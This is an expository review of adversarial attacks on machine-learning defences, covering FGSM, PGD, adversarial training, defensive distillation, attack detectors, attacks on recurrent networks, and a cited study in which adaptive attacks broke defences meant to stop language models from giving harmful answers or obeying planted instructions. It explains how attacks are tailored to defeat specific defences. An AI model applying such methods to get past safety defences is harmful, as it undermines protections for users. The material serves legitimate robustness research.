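# Adaptive and recurrent-network attacks on machine learning defences

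## Fixed attacks, adaptive attacks and recurrent networks

An *adversarial example* is an input that someone has altered, usually very slightly, so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They made barely visible changes to photographs that caused AlexNet, an image classifier, to label a series of them as ostriches. Researchers have since proposed many defences, and other researchers have broken most of them. The same is now happening with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 defences meant to stop language models from giving harmful answers or obeying planted instructions. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although the designers of most had reported success rates near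 zero. The designers had tested with stored attack texts or generic search procedures, whereas Nasr and colleagues chose and tuned their attacks for each defence.

An attacker chooses a *fixed attack* without regard to the defence, but builds an *adaptive attack* after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of it. Recurrent neural networks, which process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps, can be either targets of attacks or tools for making them. These ideas are simplest to define for image classification.

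### The attacker's problem

A classifier takes an image $x$, which is a list of pixel values, and returns a score for each possible label. Its designers train it by adjusting its parameters $\theta$ until a *loss* $L(\theta, x, y)$ is small on the training images, where $y$ is the true label and the loss is large when the classifier gives that label a low probability. An attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes the image so as to make the same loss large:

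$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Here $\delta$ is the change to the image and $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*, the most the attacker may change any pixel value. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) often uses $\varepsilon = 0.031$ for pixel values between 0 and 1, which is 8 steps on a 256-level brightness scale and too small a change for people to see.

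Szegedy and colleagues had instead looked for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label. In both versions of the problem, the direction of the change matters more than its size. On images of handwritten digits, their adversarial changes had a standard deviation of about 0.06 and reduced a classifier's accuracy to zero. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable to people, but the classifier still labelled 51 per cent of them correctly.

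The budget is part of the *threat model*, which states the conditions under which a defence should hold. According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a threat model covers the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The goal may be to cause any mistake or one particular wrong label. In malware detection, the only mistake that matters is usually classifying a malicious file as harmless. Capabilities depend on the domain. A pixel budget suits images, but a malware author can change as much of a file as he likes provided that it still does its damage. Critics have to evaluate a defence within its threat model. If its designers claimed robustness up to a certain $\varepsilon$, an attack that needs a larger one may be informative, but it does not refute that claim.

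An attacker with *white-box access* can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, the derivatives that show how the loss responds to each pixel. An attacker with *black-box access* sees only the outputs. Nasr and colleagues divide black-box attackers into those who see the scores for every possible output and those who see only the final answer. The defender should not count on the method staying secret in either case. Carlini and colleagues borrow Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography and assume that the attacker knows how the system works and lacks at most some small secret, such as a key. The defender must be able to replace that secret easily, and attackers must not be able to extract it by querying the system. Fresh random numbers drawn for each input meet these requirements, but a single random vector added to every output does not, because an attacker can find it by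 comparing the observed output with the expected one and then subtract it.

Defences are usually measured by *robust accuracy*, the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Random testing is a poor way to estimate it. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion inputs. A million random trials have just under a 0.1 per cent chance of finding a failure, while an attacker searches for one deliberately. Finding the exact worst case is usually intractable, so testers run the best attack they have, which gives an upper bound on robust accuracy. If 60 per cent of images survive, further attacks can lower that figure but not raise it. Combining several attacks gives a tighter bound, as long as the tester counts an image as lost when any one of them succeeds. Two attacks that each leave 50 per cent accuracy may together reduce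 it to zero if they fool the model on different images.

### One step and many steps

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave the first cheap way to attack a network, and it came out of their explanation of why such attacks exist. Take a linear model, which multiplies each of $n$ inputs by a weight and adds up the results. Now shift every input by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. If the weights have average size $m$, the sum moves by $\varepsilon m n$. No single input has changed by more than $\varepsilon$, but the effect grows with the number of inputs, and even a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 of them. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for the same trick to work, with the gradient in place of the weights. This is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM):

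$$x' = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

For each pixel, the sign of the gradient shows whether brightening or darkening raises the loss, and the attacker moves the pixel that way by the full budget. The attack needs only one gradient computation. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raised the error rate of a simple linear classifier to 99.9 per cent and that of a neural network to 89.4 per cent.

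FGSM is fast rather than optimal, as *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out. The gradient describes the loss close to the original image, and a single large step relies on it all the way to the edge of the budget, where the loss surface may have curved away. Kurakin and colleagues therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put this iterative attack, *projected gradient descent* (PGD), at the centre of both attack and defence:

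$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\varepsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any pixel outside the budget to the nearest allowed value. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.50, with $\varepsilon = 0.031$ and $\alpha = 0.01$. Three upward steps take it to 0.53. A fourth would take it to 0.54, so the projection sets it to 0.531. The attacker usually starts at a random point within the budget and repeats the step many times. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000 iterations.

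Mądry and colleagues tested whether PGD's results depend on where it starts by running it from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended far apart from one another, but with very similar losses and no extreme outliers. The team conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients will not do much better than PGD. Their evidence came from ordinary networks and from networks they had trained to resist attack. Both kinds had informative gradients, but a defender can make a network's gradients uninformative.

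### How far an attack adapts

At one end, the attacker replays *precomputed inputs*, which are adversarial examples computed against some other model, or against the same model before anyone defended it. Szegedy and colleagues measured how well such examples transfer between models. They built a set for each of six digit classifiers and tested every set on all six. Each set fooled its own classifier on 100 per cent of the images and the other classifiers on 2 to 87 per cent. One small network with two hidden layers misclassified only 2 per cent of the examples computed for a linear classifier but all of those computed for itself, so a test that used only the linear classifier's examples would have made it look robust.

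Running a *standard procedure* against the defended model is a much harder test. PGD uses that model's own gradients to tailor the changes to each image. The attack is still not adaptive, because the attacker chose the loss, the step rule and the function to differentiate in advance, assuming that the gradient points towards higher loss. That assumption fails if, for example, a defender rounds every pixel to one of a few coarse brightness levels before the classifier receives the image. A tiny change to a pixel nearly always leaves the rounded value the same, so the derivative is zero almost everywhere. PGD steps according to the sign of the gradient, which is then also zero, so the image doesn't change and the tester records a robust accuracy close to the accuracy without any attack. Adversarial images still exist, because an attacker can push pixels across the rounding thresholds. Athalye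 and colleagues named this effect *obfuscated gradients*, meaning gradients that are missing, random or misleading.

A *redesigned attack* is tailored to the defence. An attacker who has read the rounding code notices that the rounded image looks much like the original, so she keeps the rounding when she computes the model's output but computes the gradient as if rounding did nothing. The resulting gradient is slightly wrong but usable for ordinary PGD steps. Other defences require different changes. If a detector screens the inputs, maximising the classifier's loss alone may produce images that the detector flags, so the attacker needs a loss that covers both the classifier and the detector. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) regard the choice of loss as the key component of any adaptive attack.

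Standard PGD is thus a fixed attack, even though it uses the defended model's gradients at every step. Carlini and colleagues warn that researchers tuned the existing attacks and their default settings on earlier defences, so a failure against a new defence may only show that the attack suits it badly. An attack redesigned for one defence and reused unchanged on a later one has the same weakness. Nasr and colleagues find that testers of language models make this mistake when they use generic search algorithms without adapting them. Redesign does not always make an attack stronger, however. Against a plain network with informative gradients there may be little to redesign, and standard PGD can come close to the best attack available. The degree of adaptation therefore describes how an attacker arrived at an attack and does not measure the attack's strength.

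How much an attacker knows is also separate from whether the attack is adaptive. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017) distinguishes a zero-knowledge attacker, who does not know that a detector is in place, from a limited-knowledge attacker, who knows the type of detector and how it was trained, and a perfect-knowledge attacker, who also knows its parameters. A zero-knowledge attacker can only design attacks against the undefended model. Perfect knowledge makes it possible to redesign the attack around the detector, but a tester who has all the parameters may still run PGD with its default settings.

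### Why moving second helps

An invented example shows how much the order of moves can matter. A defender chooses between two defences, and an attacker chooses between two attacks. The entries are robust accuracies in per cent.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Defence 1 | 90 | 10 |
| Defence 2 | 10 | 90 |

If the defender knows which attack is coming, she picks defence 1 against attack A or defence 2 against attack B, and scores 90 either way. If she must commit to a defence first and the attacker can inspect it before choosing, he answers defence 1 with B and defence 2 with A, and she scores 10 either way. The available defences and attacks are the same in both cases, so her score drops only because the attacker now chooses after seeing her defence.

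The general rule holds for any set of defences $d$, any set of attacks $a$ and any accuracy table $A(d,a)$:

$$\max_{d}\,\min_{a} A(d,a) \;\le\; \min_{a}\,\max_{d} A(d,a)$$

The defender commits first on the left side of the inequality, and the attacker commits first on the right. In the example, the two sides are 10 and 90. For any defence and any attack, the defence's worst accuracy over all attacks is at most its accuracy against that attack, which is at most the best accuracy any defence achieves against that attack. Since this is true of every pair, it is also true when each side picks its best first move.

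In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a move before the other responds. *Gradient Methods for Solving Stackelberg Games* (2019) treats the defender as the leader, who fixes a model's parameters, and the attacker as the follower, who observes them and responds with the best change to the data. Testing a defence with attacks that are older than the defence reverses these roles, so it measures roughly the right-hand side of the inequality, whereas deployment usually resembles the left-hand side. Athalye and colleagues also point out that an attacker needs to find only one way through to show that a defence fails, while its designer has to show that there is none.

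Despite the inequality, the defender may still find a better defence. Suppose a third defence has a robust accuracy of 60 per cent against both attacks. It does worse than a specialist defence against a single known attack, by 60 per cent to 90, but better when the attacker moves second, by 60 per cent to 10. Tests against known attacks can therefore overrate weak defences and also rank a better one below them.

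Randomising can also help the defender. If she tosses a fair coin between defences 1 and 2 for each input and the attacker cannot see the result, her expected accuracy is 50 under either attack. *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game* (Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example with real classifiers. Half of the data points have label −1 and sit at 0 on a line. The other half have label +1 and are split evenly between −1 and +1. The attacker may move any point by at most 1. One classifier answers "+1" only to the left of −½, and the other only to the right of +½. Each alone is wrong on a quarter of the data without an attack and on all of it under attack. If the defender tosses a coin between them, the attacker has to guess which way to push the points at 0, and the error under attack falls to ¾. If the attacker must announce a direction first, the defender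 can pick the classifier that withstands it and reduce the error to ½. The attacker can prevent this by choosing the direction with a coin toss too, and the error is then ¾ whichever side moves first.

Meunier and colleagues prove this more generally. For any bounded loss that meets a mild continuity condition, moving second gives no advantage once both sides may randomise freely. If each side must make a single definite choice, there may be no stable pair of choices, which is the starting point of *Towards Optimal Randomized Strategies in Adversarial Example Game* (2023). Under the theorem, the defender's best mixture loses nothing by being public, but its accuracy may still be poor, as an error of ¾ shows, and she first has to find it.

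### Training with the attacker in the loop

*Adversarial training* is the attempt to find something like the third defence. Mądry and colleagues write its objective as

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of images and labels. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem from above. The outer minimum asks for parameters whose loss stays low even after the attacker has responded, so the formula puts the defender in the unfavourable first position from the outset. In practice, each training step takes a batch of images, runs PGD on them against the current parameters, and then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the attacked images. At the next step the old adversarial examples are out of date and PGD computes new ones.

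Goodfellow and colleagues had already done this with FGSM, cutting their network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4 to 17.9 per cent. They also noted that the sign function is flat, so training cannot use its derivative to anticipate how the attacker would react to a change in the parameters. Mądry and colleagues get round this by solving the inner problem as well as they can and taking the gradient of the loss at the point found. Danskin's theorem, a classical result, supports this shortcut when that point is the true and only maximum. Goodfellow's results suggest a second weakness of training on FGSM. Examples computed on the undefended network fooled the trained one 19.6 per cent of the time, slightly more often than examples computed from its own gradients. An attacker with the model's own gradients should do at least as well as one using examples from another model, and Athalye and colleagues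 treat the reverse as a sign that the gradients are misleading. The gap here is too small to prove much, but Carlini and colleagues confirm that weak forms of adversarial training can defeat FGSM by making the gradients misleading.

The networks that Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD attacks kept an accuracy of more than 89 per cent on MNIST and 46 per cent on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, against the strongest white-box attacks they tried. Against weaker black-box attacks, accuracy was above 95 and 64 per cent. A loss near zero on every allowed change would in effect guarantee robustness to those changes, but PGD may not find the worst one, and the objective does not cover changes outside the chosen budget. More than eight years later, *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes adversarial training as robust in practice, but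 lists three drawbacks: it scales poorly to large models, does not carry over to other threat models, and lowers accuracy on ordinary inputs.

### What recurrence adds

The classifiers so far take in an image all at once. A *recurrent neural network* (RNN) takes a sequence $x_1, x_2, \dots, x_T$, such as the words of a sentence or short slices of a recording, one item at a time. Between items it keeps a list of numbers called the *hidden state*, $h_t$. In the simplest version the update is

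$$h_t = \tanh\big(W x_t + U h_{t-1} + b\big)$$

The matrix $W$ weighs the new item, $U$ weighs the old state, $b$ is a constant, and the function $\tanh$ keeps every number between −1 and 1. A further layer turns $h_t$ into an output. The parameters are the same at every step, and only the state changes, so $h_t$ works as a running summary of everything up to item $t$. Training such a network on long sequences is difficult, since the influence of an early item on a late output passes through one multiplication per step and tends to shrink towards nothing. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber introduced the *long short-term memory* (LSTM) in 1997 to deal with this. An LSTM carries a second list, the cell state $c_t$, and updates it mostly by addition:

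$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot \tilde{c}_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t)$$

Here $\tilde{c}_t$ is the new content that the network proposes at step $t$, and $\odot$ multiplies the lists entry by entry. The network computes the *gates* $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, from the current item and the previous hidden state. They control, respectively, how much old memory to keep, how much new content to add and how much of the memory to output. With $f_t$ near 1 and $i_t$ near 0, a memory can last for many steps. Transformers, which use attention instead of recurrence, have since replaced recurrent networks in most language processing.

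An RNN can play three different parts in an attack, and papers with "recurrent" in the title may concern any of them.

It can be the target. The attacker then alters items of a sequence, and a change to an early item lives on in the hidden state and can affect every later output. To find a good change by gradient, the attacker has to differentiate back through all the steps:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_1} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h_T}\left(\prod_{t=2}^{T}\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}}\right)\frac{\partial h_1}{\partial x_1}$$

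When the loss is on the final output, the long product in the gradient that hampers training can also hamper the attack. Athalye and colleagues list vanishing and exploding gradients among the causes of gradient obfuscation. A small gradient alone does little harm to PGD, which uses only the gradient's sign. PGD has trouble when rounding errors swamp the gradient or when the gradient no longer reflects the effect of a change as large as the budget allows.

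An RNN can also generate the attack, producing a sequence one item at a time, such as the words of a message or a series of inputs to another system. Its hidden state stores information about the items produced so far. Training the RNN takes a lot of computation, but generating new attacks afterwards takes little.

A recurrent network can also compute the steps of an attack on another model, which need not be recurrent. PGD uses a hand-written rule, a step of size $\alpha$ along the sign of the current gradient, and does not store previous ones. A *learned optimiser* replaces that rule with a network whose hidden state can summarise earlier gradients. PGD is iterative but not recurrent in this sense, because it carries only the current image from one step to the next.

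None of these roles determines whether an attack is adaptive. If someone trains an LSTM attacker on old defences and runs it unchanged on a new one, the attack is fixed, no matter how much information the network keeps from step to step. The attack that treated rounding as if it did nothing was adaptive, even though it had no learned memory. To attribute a success to recurrence, an experimenter would have to compare the recurrent attack with a memoryless one that has the same knowledge of the defence, access to the model and amount of computation.

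## 2013 to 2017: defences tested against known attacks

By the end of 2013, researchers had used gradients to fool both malware detectors and image classifiers. In the 2013 conference paper *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) altered malicious PDF files until several widely used kinds of classifier accepted them. They suggested that designers use the attack to compare classifiers before choosing one. Szegedy and colleagues, working on images, concluded that neural networks compute functions with abrupt jumps, where a barely perceptible change to an image changes its label. On that view, adversarial examples lie in blind spots that better training might remove. Goodfellow and colleagues drew nearly the opposite conclusion from their linear explanation and pointed out that simple linear classifiers are also vulnerable to adversarial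 examples.

Both groups considered training on attacked images. Szegedy and colleagues found each adversarial example with L-BFGS, an optimisation method too slow to run inside a training loop, whereas the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) was quick enough. Even so, Goodfellow and colleagues knew of no model that both resisted attack and matched the best accuracy on ordinary images.

Designers of new defences tested them against the few attacks already published, and some thought this was enough. Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, argued that these attacks were close to optimal against any model, so an attacker who knew about the new defence would have no clear way to exploit that knowledge. If this were right, a defence that withstood a published attack would have withstood something close to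 the strongest possible attack.

### Training on one-step attacks

The argument fails for networks trained on FGSM examples, because the training changes the gradient on which FGSM relies. Such training lowers the loss at a single point, the image $x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}$ that the attack produces, and it can succeed in two ways:

$$L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \approx \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx 0 \qquad\text{or}\qquad L(\theta, x_{\mathrm{FGSM}}, y) \ll \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

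On the left, FGSM finds no damaging changes because the network is robust. On the right, damaging changes still exist, but FGSM misses them. Before training, the loss may rise steadily in one direction along a line through the image, so FGSM moves in that direction and does damage. Training can lower the loss all along that side, as the designer hopes. It can also leave the loss there high and add a small dent beside the image, so that the slope at the image points in the opposite direction. FGSM then moves in that direction, where the loss is low, and fails.

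Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found the second outcome in a version of Inception v3, a large classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection. Kurakin's group had trained it on Step-LL, a variant of FGSM that pushes an image towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. With $\varepsilon = 16/256$, Step-LL raised the ordinary Inception v3's error rate from 22.0 to 69.6 per cent. The trained version's error rate rose to only 26.6 per cent under the same attack, but reached 35 to 36 per cent on examples computed on other networks.

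Tramèr and colleagues made the attack far more effective with a small change. They used half the budget $\varepsilon$ to move each pixel randomly up or down, then computed the gradient at the new point and used the other half for a Step-LL move. This still took only one gradient computation, and it raised the trained network's error rate to 64.8 per cent. Two ordinary gradient steps reached only 58.3 per cent, so a random first step worked better than one that followed the gradient at the original image. That gradient pointed in an unhelpful direction, but it had not vanished. Its average size was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the ordinary network.

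Adding the random step to training as well did not solve the problem. On MNIST, a network trained this way kept more than 90 per cent accuracy against the randomised one-step attack but 18.0 per cent against 20 steps of PGD. Training on PGD examples makes the shortcut harder to take but needs much more computation. Tramèr and colleagues instead took some training examples from other, fixed networks, so that changes to the trained network could not weaken those attacks. For a second ImageNet classifier, this lowered the worst error rate over a range of transferred attacks from 34.5 to 27.0 per cent. Many-step white-box attacks still worked. *Single-step Adversarial training with Dropout Scheduling* (2020) later claimed that one-step training gives robustness to both one-step and many-step attacks when random parts of the network are also switched off on a schedule.

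Average scores could also hide such weaknesses. A competition at the NIPS conference in 2017 ranked defences by their average accuracy over all submitted attacks. Tramèr and colleagues report that the winner averaged 95.3 per cent but fell to 11.8 per cent on some attacks. Another entry, which randomly perturbed images before passing them to a model built by Tramèr and colleagues, never fell below 53.6 per cent. An attacker who could choose among the submitted attacks could have reduced the winner's accuracy far below its average.

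### Defensive distillation

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had developed *distillation* to train a small network to imitate a large one. Papernot and colleagues used it to train a second network of the same size as the first, in the hope that the copy would be harder to attack. Their method, *defensive distillation*, works through the softmax, the last layer of a classifier, which turns a raw score $z_i$ for each label, called a *logit*, into a probability:

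$$F_i(x) = \frac{e^{z_i(x)/T}}{\sum_l e^{z_l(x)/T}}$$

The *temperature* $T$ is normally 1, and a higher value pulls the probabilities closer together. The designer trains the first network at a high temperature and records its probabilities for every training image. She then trains the second network, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities instead of the plain labels. She sets $T$ back to 1 when using the second network after training.

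Papernot and colleagues gave two reasons why this should help. First, the labels contain information about how the classes resemble each other. For example, a badly written 7 might carry the label "0.6 for 7, 0.4 for 1". Training on this information may stop the second network from fitting single images too tightly. Second, they showed that, for fixed logits, raising $T$ shrinks the derivative of every probability with respect to every pixel. They supposed that the weights would preserve this low sensitivity after $T$ returned to 1, but said this needed further analysis.

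They tested the defence with their own earlier attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which uses gradients to choose a few pixels and changes each by a large amount. For each of 100 test images, they tried to produce all nine wrong labels, altering at most 112 input values. On MNIST, the attack succeeded in 95.89 per cent of attempts without distillation and 0.45 per cent with distillation at $T = 100$. On CIFAR-10, the rate fell from 87.89 to 5.11 per cent. Accuracy on ordinary images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. After distillation, the mean size of the gradients was below $10^{-40}$ for 7,908 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, compared with 8 images before. Papernot and McDaniel (2016) then reported in *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* that the defence also withstood FGSM.

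The weak point was the assumption that the logits stay fixed. As *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* explains, a network trained at temperature $T$ can make up for the division by $T$ by producing logits about $T$ times larger. The summed size of the logits averaged 5.8 in an ordinary MNIST network and 482 in one distilled at $T = 100$. If there are two labels and training calls for a probability of 0.993 for the correct one, its logit must lead by 5 at $T = 1$ and by 500 at $T = 100$. When the designer sets $T$ back to 1, the lead of 500 remains, and the wrong label gets a probability of about $e^{-500}$, or $10^{-217}$, which is too small for a 32-bit number and is stored as zero. The derivative of either probability is proportional to the product of the two probabilities, so it becomes zero too. An attack that follows this derivative makes no progress, even if a small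 change to the image would reverse the order of the logits.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, undid the enlargement by scaling down the inputs to the softmax. With this and two other minor changes to a standard attack, they made the network assign the chosen wrong label to 96.4 per cent of MNIST images, altering 4.7 per cent of the pixels on average.

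In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* they replaced the loss altogether. For a target label $t$, the version of the *Carlini and Wagner attack* that measures Euclidean distance solves

$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} z_i(x') - z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The first term keeps the change small. The second compares the target's logit with the largest logit among the other classes, and it stays above zero until the target's logit is the largest. The constant $\kappa$ sets how large a margin the attacker wants, and a binary search finds a suitable weight $c$. Because $f$ uses logits rather than softmax outputs, its gradient remains usable when the probabilities have rounded to 0 and 1. The older L-BFGS attack, which had failed on distilled networks, also worked once the two researchers gave it the new loss, so its optimiser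 had not caused the earlier failure.

The new attack made distilled networks assign the attacker's chosen label to every image tested, on both MNIST and CIFAR-10. So did two variants, one limiting the number of altered pixels and the other the largest change to any pixel. For randomly chosen target labels, distillation raised the average Euclidean distance between an image and its adversarial version from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. The CIFAR-10 distance nearly doubled, but the altered images still looked much like the originals.

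Carlini and Wagner also repeated the temperature experiment. JSMA's success rate fell as $T$ rose, as Papernot and colleagues had found, but the distance that the new attack needed did not depend on $T$ (the correlation was −0.05). Raising the temperature had made the old attacks fail without moving the adversarial examples further away. An attacker did not need the distilled network's gradients either, because examples that an ordinary network misclassified by a wide margin ($\kappa = 40$) fooled the distilled one almost every time.

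Dividing the logits by $T$ should have restored the gradients for FGSM too, but FGSM still failed, and the reason remained unexplained. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) classifies distillation as *gradient masking*, an older name for obfuscated gradients, and notes that the designers of distillation later revised it to address the numerical instabilities.

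### Ten ways to detect an attack

Since classifying adversarial images correctly had proved hard, several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* tests ten such detectors from the first seven papers on the idea. Carlini and Wagner acted as attackers with zero, limited and perfect knowledge of the defence. With limited knowledge, they trained a copy of the defence on separate data, attacked the copy, and relied on the resulting adversarial images to transfer to the original.

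To include a detector in the loss of a perfect-knowledge attack, the pair treated "adversarial" as one more label. If the classifier has $N$ labels with logits $z_i(x)$, and the detector's output $D(x)$ is positive for images it flags, the combined scores are

$$G_i(x) = z_i(x)\ \text{ for } i \le N, \qquad G_{N+1}(x) = \big(D(x)+1\big)\cdot \max_j z_j(x)$$

Suppose the largest logit is 10. With $D = 0.5$, the extra label has the highest score, 15, so the detector rejects the image. With $D = -0.5$, the extra label scores only 5, below the largest logit. The attacker runs the ordinary attack on $G$, targeting one of the incorrect labels from the original set. If the attack succeeds, the classifier mislabels the image and the detector accepts it.

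The table gives results for five detectors. Its last column shows the average Euclidean distance to an adversarial example, without and with the defence, when the attacker has perfect knowledge.

| Detector | Share of zero-knowledge attacks stopped | Distance without and with the defence |
|---|---|---|
| Extra "adversarial" class, MNIST | 98.5% | 2.05 → 2.26 |
| Separate detector network, MNIST | 98% | 2.05 → 2.31 |
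| Detector reading inner layers, CIFAR-10 | 81%, with 28% false alarms | 0.169 → 0.227 |
| Variation under dropout, MNIST | 75% | 2.05 → 3.68 |
| Blurring the image, MNIST | 80% | no increase |

The first three rows are detectors that use a neural network to spot attacks, and Carlini and Wagner rank this family as the least effective. The inner-layer detector had caught 99 per cent of FGSM and JSMA examples, but a stronger attack did better, even when the attacker did not know about the detector. Against the extra-class defence, an attacker with limited knowledge could compute examples on a copy, and these succeeded 98 per cent of the time, as often as against an undefended network.

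Three detectors relied on principal component analysis, which expresses an image as a sum of patterns ordered by how much they vary across the data. The first flagged images that made unusual use of the least important patterns. It worked on MNIST because the border pixels of the images are nearly always black and attacks tend to brighten them slightly. An attacker can leave those pixels alone, and on CIFAR-10 there was no difference to detect. The second kept only the first 25 patterns, which made a simple network almost three times harder to attack but still easier to attack than an undefended convolutional network. The third, which examined inner layers, caught 62 per cent of zero-knowledge attacks on MNIST at its first stage, with 37 per cent false alarms.

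Two detectors compared statistical distributions. The first, a general test for whether two sets of images come from the same source, failed to detect a set of 100 adversarial images even when the attacker made no attempt to evade it. The second measured how closely an image's final-layer features resembled those of training images with the same label. On CIFAR-10, 80 per cent of adversarial images scored better on this measure than the originals. On MNIST, the detector worked until the attacker changed the loss function to penalise low resemblance. This raised the distance between the adversarial and original images from 2.05 to 3.81, at which people begin to notice the changes.

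Blurring was easy to defeat, because averaging neighbouring pixels just adds a layer that the attacker can differentiate through. The dropout detector was harder. It runs an image through the network many times, switching off random parts on each pass, and flags the image if the outputs vary too much. Carlini and Wagner first included this variation in the combined score $G$, but the detector still caught 60 per cent of the attacks, because the variation depends on probabilities instead of logits and no single weight $c$ suited the whole search. They then left the detector out of the loss, fixed several randomly thinned versions of the network, and searched for an image that all of them would give the same wrong label. Such an image produces little variation, and this attack succeeded 98 per cent of the time. If they had stopped at their first loss, they would have reported a fairly strong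 defence. On CIFAR-10, dropout still made attackers change the image about five times as much, though the change remained invisible. Carlini and Wagner called it the only one of the ten defences not completely broken.

### How far the breaks generalised

These results refuted the claim that published attacks were close to optimal for every model, but not all of them show that adaptation was the reason. Six of the ten detectors did significantly worse than their designers believed even against an attacker who did not know they were there, so a stronger attack was enough to reveal their weakness. The evidence from distillation is mixed. Carlini and Wagner chose logits with its vanishing gradients in mind, but two of their three attacks also improved on earlier ones against undefended networks, where they needed only a half to a tenth of the distortion. The clearest evidence for adaptation comes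 from the two network detectors on MNIST. They caught about 98 per cent of the attacks when the attacker ignored them and none when he attacked the defended model, although he used the same search method in both cases.

A designer could also attribute each failure to a flaw specific to that defence. Distillation had produced numbers too small for the computer to store, one-step training had distorted the loss near the image, and a detector had relied on black borders. Designers could see how each flaw might be repaired, and Carlini and Wagner recommended further work on randomised defences. They had also found a different loss by hand for several of the defences, so they did not yet have a general method that others could apply to the next proposal. Even existing defences were difficult to check, because the designers of seven of the ten detectors had not released their code and Carlini and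 Wagner had to rebuild those defences before attacking them.

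## 2016 to 2019: recurrent networks as targets and as writers of attack sequences

The detectors and distilled networks that Carlini and Wagner attacked all classified images, where an attacker can change any pixel by a tiny amount and the number of pixels stays the same. Sequences such as sentences or records of a program's behaviour are less convenient to attack. Their items are discrete, so an attacker cannot add 0.01 to a word and get another word. They also vary in length, so an attacker may be able to insert items as well as alter them. Inserting an item shifts every later item by one place and, in a recurrent neural network (RNN), also changes every later hidden state.

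### Gradients from an unrolled network

Earlier gradient attacks assumed networks without an RNN's feedback loop. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) removed the loop by *unrolling* the network, writing out one copy of the recurrent layer for each item in the input sequence. The result is an ordinary deep network, so the chain rule gives the derivative of any output with respect to any input item.

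Their main target was an LSTM that classified film reviews as positive or negative. It represented each word of a 10,000-word dictionary by an *embedding*, a list of 128 numbers, and averaged its internal representations over the whole review before choosing a label. This averaging probably made the attack easier, because it gives every word a short path to the output, which makes the word's gradient less likely to vanish.

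An ordinary gradient step would move a word to a point in the embedding space where there is no word. Papernot and colleagues instead picked a position $i$ and searched the dictionary $D$ for the replacement $z$ that minimises

$$\big\|\,\mathrm{sign}(x_i - z) - \mathrm{sign}(J_i)\,\big\|$$

where $x_i$ is the embedding of the present word and $J_i$ is the derivative of the current label's score with respect to it. Suppose embeddings had three coordinates and the signs of $J_i$ were +, −, +. The ideal replacement would have a lower first coordinate, a higher second and a lower third, so that every coordinate moves against the gradient and the score falls. This is the fast gradient sign method restricted to real words. The attack replaced one word after another until the label changed.

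The attack raised the error rate on about 2,000 training reviews to 100 per cent, changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews that averaged 71.06 words. One negative review began "I wouldn't rent this one", and replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough to change its label. The 100 per cent error rate is less impressive because the attack could replace any number of words. The reviews also came from the training set, on which the LSTM had been perfect, whereas its accuracy on new reviews was 78.21 per cent. The share of words changed, about one in eight, is a more useful measure, and readers would notice many of those changes.

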